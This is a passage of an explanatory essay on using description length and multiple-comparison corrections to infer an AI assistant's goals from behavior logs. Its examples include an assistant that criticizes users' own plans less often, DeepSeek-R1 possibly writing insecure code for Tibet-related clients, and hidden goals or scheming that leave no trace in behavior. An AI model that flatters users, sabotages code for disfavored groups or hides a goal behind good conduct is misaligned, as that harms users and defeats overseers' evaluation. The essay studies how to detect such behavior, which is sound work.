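| Criticizes 80% of flawed plans | 0 | 722 | 722 |
| The same, with an exception for authors | about 25 | 635 | about 660 |

The exception saves 722 − 635 = 87 bits. Naming one slice among the 1,313,600 with up to three conditions takes log₂(1,313,600), or about 20 bits. Specifying a second rate takes about 5 more, since an estimated number usually takes half of log₂ of the number of cases. After subtracting these 25 bits, the exception shortens the description by about 62 bits.

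Stating an exception for a weaker deviation would take more bits than it saved. If the assistant had criticized 70% of users' own plans and 82.5% of the others, the exception would save only about 10 bits, and the shorter description would treat the shortfall as noise. But the number of bits needed to state the exception depends on how the evaluator found the slice. If authorship was one of 20 features on a shortlist, naming it takes 4 bits, and even the weak exception saves roughly as many bits as it takes to state.

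### Why the charge works like a Bonferroni correction

The 20 bits act as a correction for multiple comparisons. The connection comes from the no-hypercompression inequality, which *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) uses to find unusual structures in networks. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that another code saves k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

Saving at least k bits means that the other code gives the data a probability at least 2ᵏ times as high as the null does. The other code's probabilities for all such datasets add up to at most 1, so the null gives those datasets a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ.

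If each slice has its own code, the chance that at least one of the 1,313,600 codes saves k bits is at most 1,313,600 × 2⁻ᵏ, or 2^−(k − 20.3). Subtracting 20.3 bits from the saving is therefore the same as multiplying the p-value by the number of slices, as Bonferroni does. To keep the chance of a false discovery below 5%, a slice has to save 20.3 bits to cover its name and another log₂(20) = 4.3 bits to meet the 5% threshold.

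*Robust subgroup discovery* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2021) builds this penalty into a search. The penalty for a slice depends on how many conditions it has, which features they use and which values those features take. In a dataset on 197 cars with 17 variables, the slice "heavy, and at most 8 km per liter in the city" gets a penalty of 16 bits. With 100 yes/no features, the same scheme would give a penalty of about 9 bits to a slice with one condition and 24 to a slice with three. This has the same effect as giving simple slices a larger share of α.

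Their algorithm, SSD++, adds subgroups to an ordered list and assigns each case to the first subgroup that fits. Once "the user wrote the plan" is on the list, "the message contains 'my plan'" can save bits only on the remaining cases, so twenty versions of one deviation don't become twenty exceptions.

According to *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* (2018), the guarantee holds for any code the analyst chooses before seeing the data. The 87 bits come from rates fitted to the log, so they don't meet this condition, and the 5 bits for the extra rate correct for this only approximately. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) adds that when the null hypothesis is a whole family of distributions, the inequality usually holds for only some of them. This doesn't affect the evaluator's test as long as the 80% was a prediction and not an average taken from the same log.

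### Does a shorter description show a real pattern?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that how well a pattern compresses a dataset doesn't show whether the pattern is real. Any dataset can be split into any chosen pattern and a remainder, and how well the pattern compresses the data depends on both. Changing the other causes that shape the data can therefore make a real pattern compress it worse than a bogus one.

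Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 users in the invented log had written their own plans, and the assistant treated authors and non-authors exactly as before. Encoding the log with the exception would take about 12 fewer bits, but naming the exception takes 20, so the evaluator would leave it out even though only the mix of users had changed, not the assistant's disposition. Description length measures whether a particular log justifies an exception, so a log that doesn't justify one isn't evidence that the assistant treats everyone alike. With ten times as many conversations in the same mix, the exception would shorten the encoding by about 116 bits, and naming it would still take 20.

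McAllister also rejects successful prediction as a mark of real patterns. He argues that a dataset of every observation ever made would contain all patterns, each with some level of noise, whatever order people examined the data in. That is true of the dataset, but the order matters for the person choosing the pattern, because someone who chooses after looking at the data has millions to choose from. Testing on new data removes that freedom, and description length penalizes it. McAllister accepts that prediction shows how far a claim extends, which is all an evaluator needs from it.

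Other critics still define patterns by compression but want a stricter test. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to exclude patterns that one can ignore without losing information. Suñé and Martínez argue in *Real patterns and indispensability* that Ladyman and Ross's definition fails to do this. Their own definition is based on how much a pattern shortens the description of the data once other information is available. This helps with the worry that authorship is only a proxy for plan length. The evaluator can include plan length in the description first, then count how many bits authorship still saves. If it saves almost none, the exception should mention length.

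### Three readings of DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

CrowdStrike's finding about code for clients in Tibet is not yet a confirmed split, and counting bits leads to the same conclusion as the Bonferroni threshold did. Raising the predicted rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2% for one wording saves about 7 bits over 250 responses, about the same number needed to specify one wording among 120. If a larger study did confirm that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong make the code less secure, at least three explanations would fit.

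The first possible explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 deliberately writes bad code for people the Chinese government opposes. In that case, sabotage would replace the goal of helping the user. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to do this.

CrowdStrike instead suggests that the model learned associations, though it stresses that it can't determine the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training a model to comply may have taught it to connect words such as "Falun Gong" with negative traits, and those words may then trigger bad behavior in general. On this account, the model still has the goal of helping the user, with an exception for certain words.

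Or perhaps any strange and irrelevant detail in the system prompt disrupts the model's work. The flaws would then be errors unrelated to politics.

The accounts predict different results for splits that the Tibet comparison can't separate:

| Split | Sabotage | Negative associations | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tracking "Chinese hackers" or "malicious hackers" | More flaws for "Chinese" | At least as many for "malicious" | Similar rates |
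| Tibetan exile group or Chinese government office in Tibet | More flaws for the exiles only | More flaws for both | More flaws for both |
| Odd but harmless client, such as a puppet theater in Greenland | No change | No change | More flaws |
| Security flaws or ordinary bugs | Only security flaws increase | Either could increase | Both increase |

CrowdStrike's experiment included both phrases about hackers. If its design was the one that gives 121 wordings, each phrase appeared in nine of them, for 2,250 responses per phrase. That is enough to detect a gap of about 3 percentage points 80% of the time, so CrowdStrike could make this comparison without running the model again. By contrast, the high rate of flawed code reported for Islamic State is consistent with all three accounts.

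One of CrowdStrike's examples is relevant to the last row. For a financial institution in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment code that exposed secret values and handled user data insecurely, but the code wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to be in. A saboteur would want the client to install the code, so a program that can't run fits disruption or general bad behavior better. However, this is a single response that CrowdStrike chose as an illustration.

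The model's written reasoning is also available, but it may be of limited help. When DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for doing the task, and sometimes a remark that the group was sensitive, before a one-line refusal. If the reasoning doesn't indicate that a refusal is coming, it may not indicate a security flaw either. A stated plan to weaken the code would therefore be strong evidence of sabotage, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence against it.

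A replacement goal also has to explain both the refusals and the insecure code. "Comply with the Chinese government's rules" explains why the model refuses requests involving Falun Gong, but not why it writes insecure code for Tibet, because no rule that CrowdStrike cites calls for that.

### A goal that fits everything

Someone who favors one account of an AI system's goal can always widen it to cover a deviation. Suppose they say that the assistant wants what is best for each user, and that authors benefit from encouragement. If the assistant turns out to be harsh with people who write business plans, they can say that those people benefit from a warning. Dennett described the same move in interpreting people. If Ella, who supposedly did not want to die, shoots herself, a determined interpreter can claim that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invent a reason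 for that mistake.

Description length penalizes adding explicit exceptions to a goal. Each exception has to shorten the description of the log by more bits than it takes to state, and a goal with enough exceptions to fit any log would be as long as the log. Dennett made a similar point about giving each frame a name. "F" looks like a very short description, but a system with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long. Millhouse (2021) proposes a related test based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as an instance of a pattern. If the pattern really fits, a short program can interpret the system that way.

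A vague goal such as "wants what is best for each user" avoids the penalty for complexity because the phrase is short and the person applying it supplies all the flexibility. Proença and colleagues call the penalty for stating a model the most subjective part of the method, and it is far more subjective for an English sentence than for a list of conditions. A better safeguard is to write down each goal's predictions in advance, test them in contexts that nobody used to formulate the goal, and give no credit to a goal that yields no predictions.

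For example, the evaluator could collect 200 conversations in which the user's best friend wrote the flawed plan. The exception for authors predicts that the assistant will criticize 87.5% of the plans, while the replacement goal of not upsetting users might predict 50%. If the assistant criticizes 100 plans, the replies take 319 bits to record under the exception and 200 under the replacement goal. If it criticizes 175, they take 109 and 200. Either result would decide between the two accounts, which the original log could not do because both fit it equally well. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* also notes that bits saved against a fixed null hypothesis in separate experiments can be added up and still limit the rate of false positives, which isn't true of multiplied p-values.

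*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that a system's past choices only partly determine what it will do in a new environment. The same choices are compatible with different internal models of the world, and these can make different actions best. The paper derives limits on the system's beliefs from behavioral data. An evaluator may therefore get a range of rates for a new context instead of one number, and if the ranges for two goals overlap, the evaluator will need a different test to distinguish them.

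*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tried to recover the motives and values of language model agents with 36 behavioral profiles from over 1.5 million sequences of their actions. Programs trained on the sequences identified what an agent was pursuing with 98–100% accuracy, but were much worse at identifying its underlying values. Agents with neutral values were hard to tell from others, and so were agents with good values, since helpful behavior is compatible with many values. The study tested only certain sizes of program, and larger ones might do better. Still, the result suggests an evaluator could establish that the assistant goes easy on authors without being able to establish why.

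Values inferred from one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews several attempts to measure models' values. In one, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function, which scores how much a model favors each outcome. Liu and colleagues found that models' priorities shift when the models answer freely instead of picking from a list. The review concludes that models do have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them. In the terms used here, the utility function is a goal attribution and the question format is a feature. If the residuals differ by format, "the model's values" may describe only how it answers multiple-choice questions.

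Language models are also harder to interpret than animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can guess an animal's drives fairly safely, but are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. The lenient assistant may want to please authors, or it may believe that people who wrote their own plans have thought them through. To help distinguish these explanations, we could send the same plan twice with the same claim of authorship, asking once for a reply to the user and once for a private grade. Leniency only in the reply would point to a wish to please, while leniency in both would fit a mistaken belief.

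A hidden goal might leave no residual. Arghal and colleagues warn that a capable system with a bad goal may behave well because good behavior serves that goal, so success becomes weaker evidence of a good goal as systems improve. They also note that the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems is limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls. The useful slices are those where the suspected and stated goals would lead to different actions, and an ordinary log may contain very few of them.
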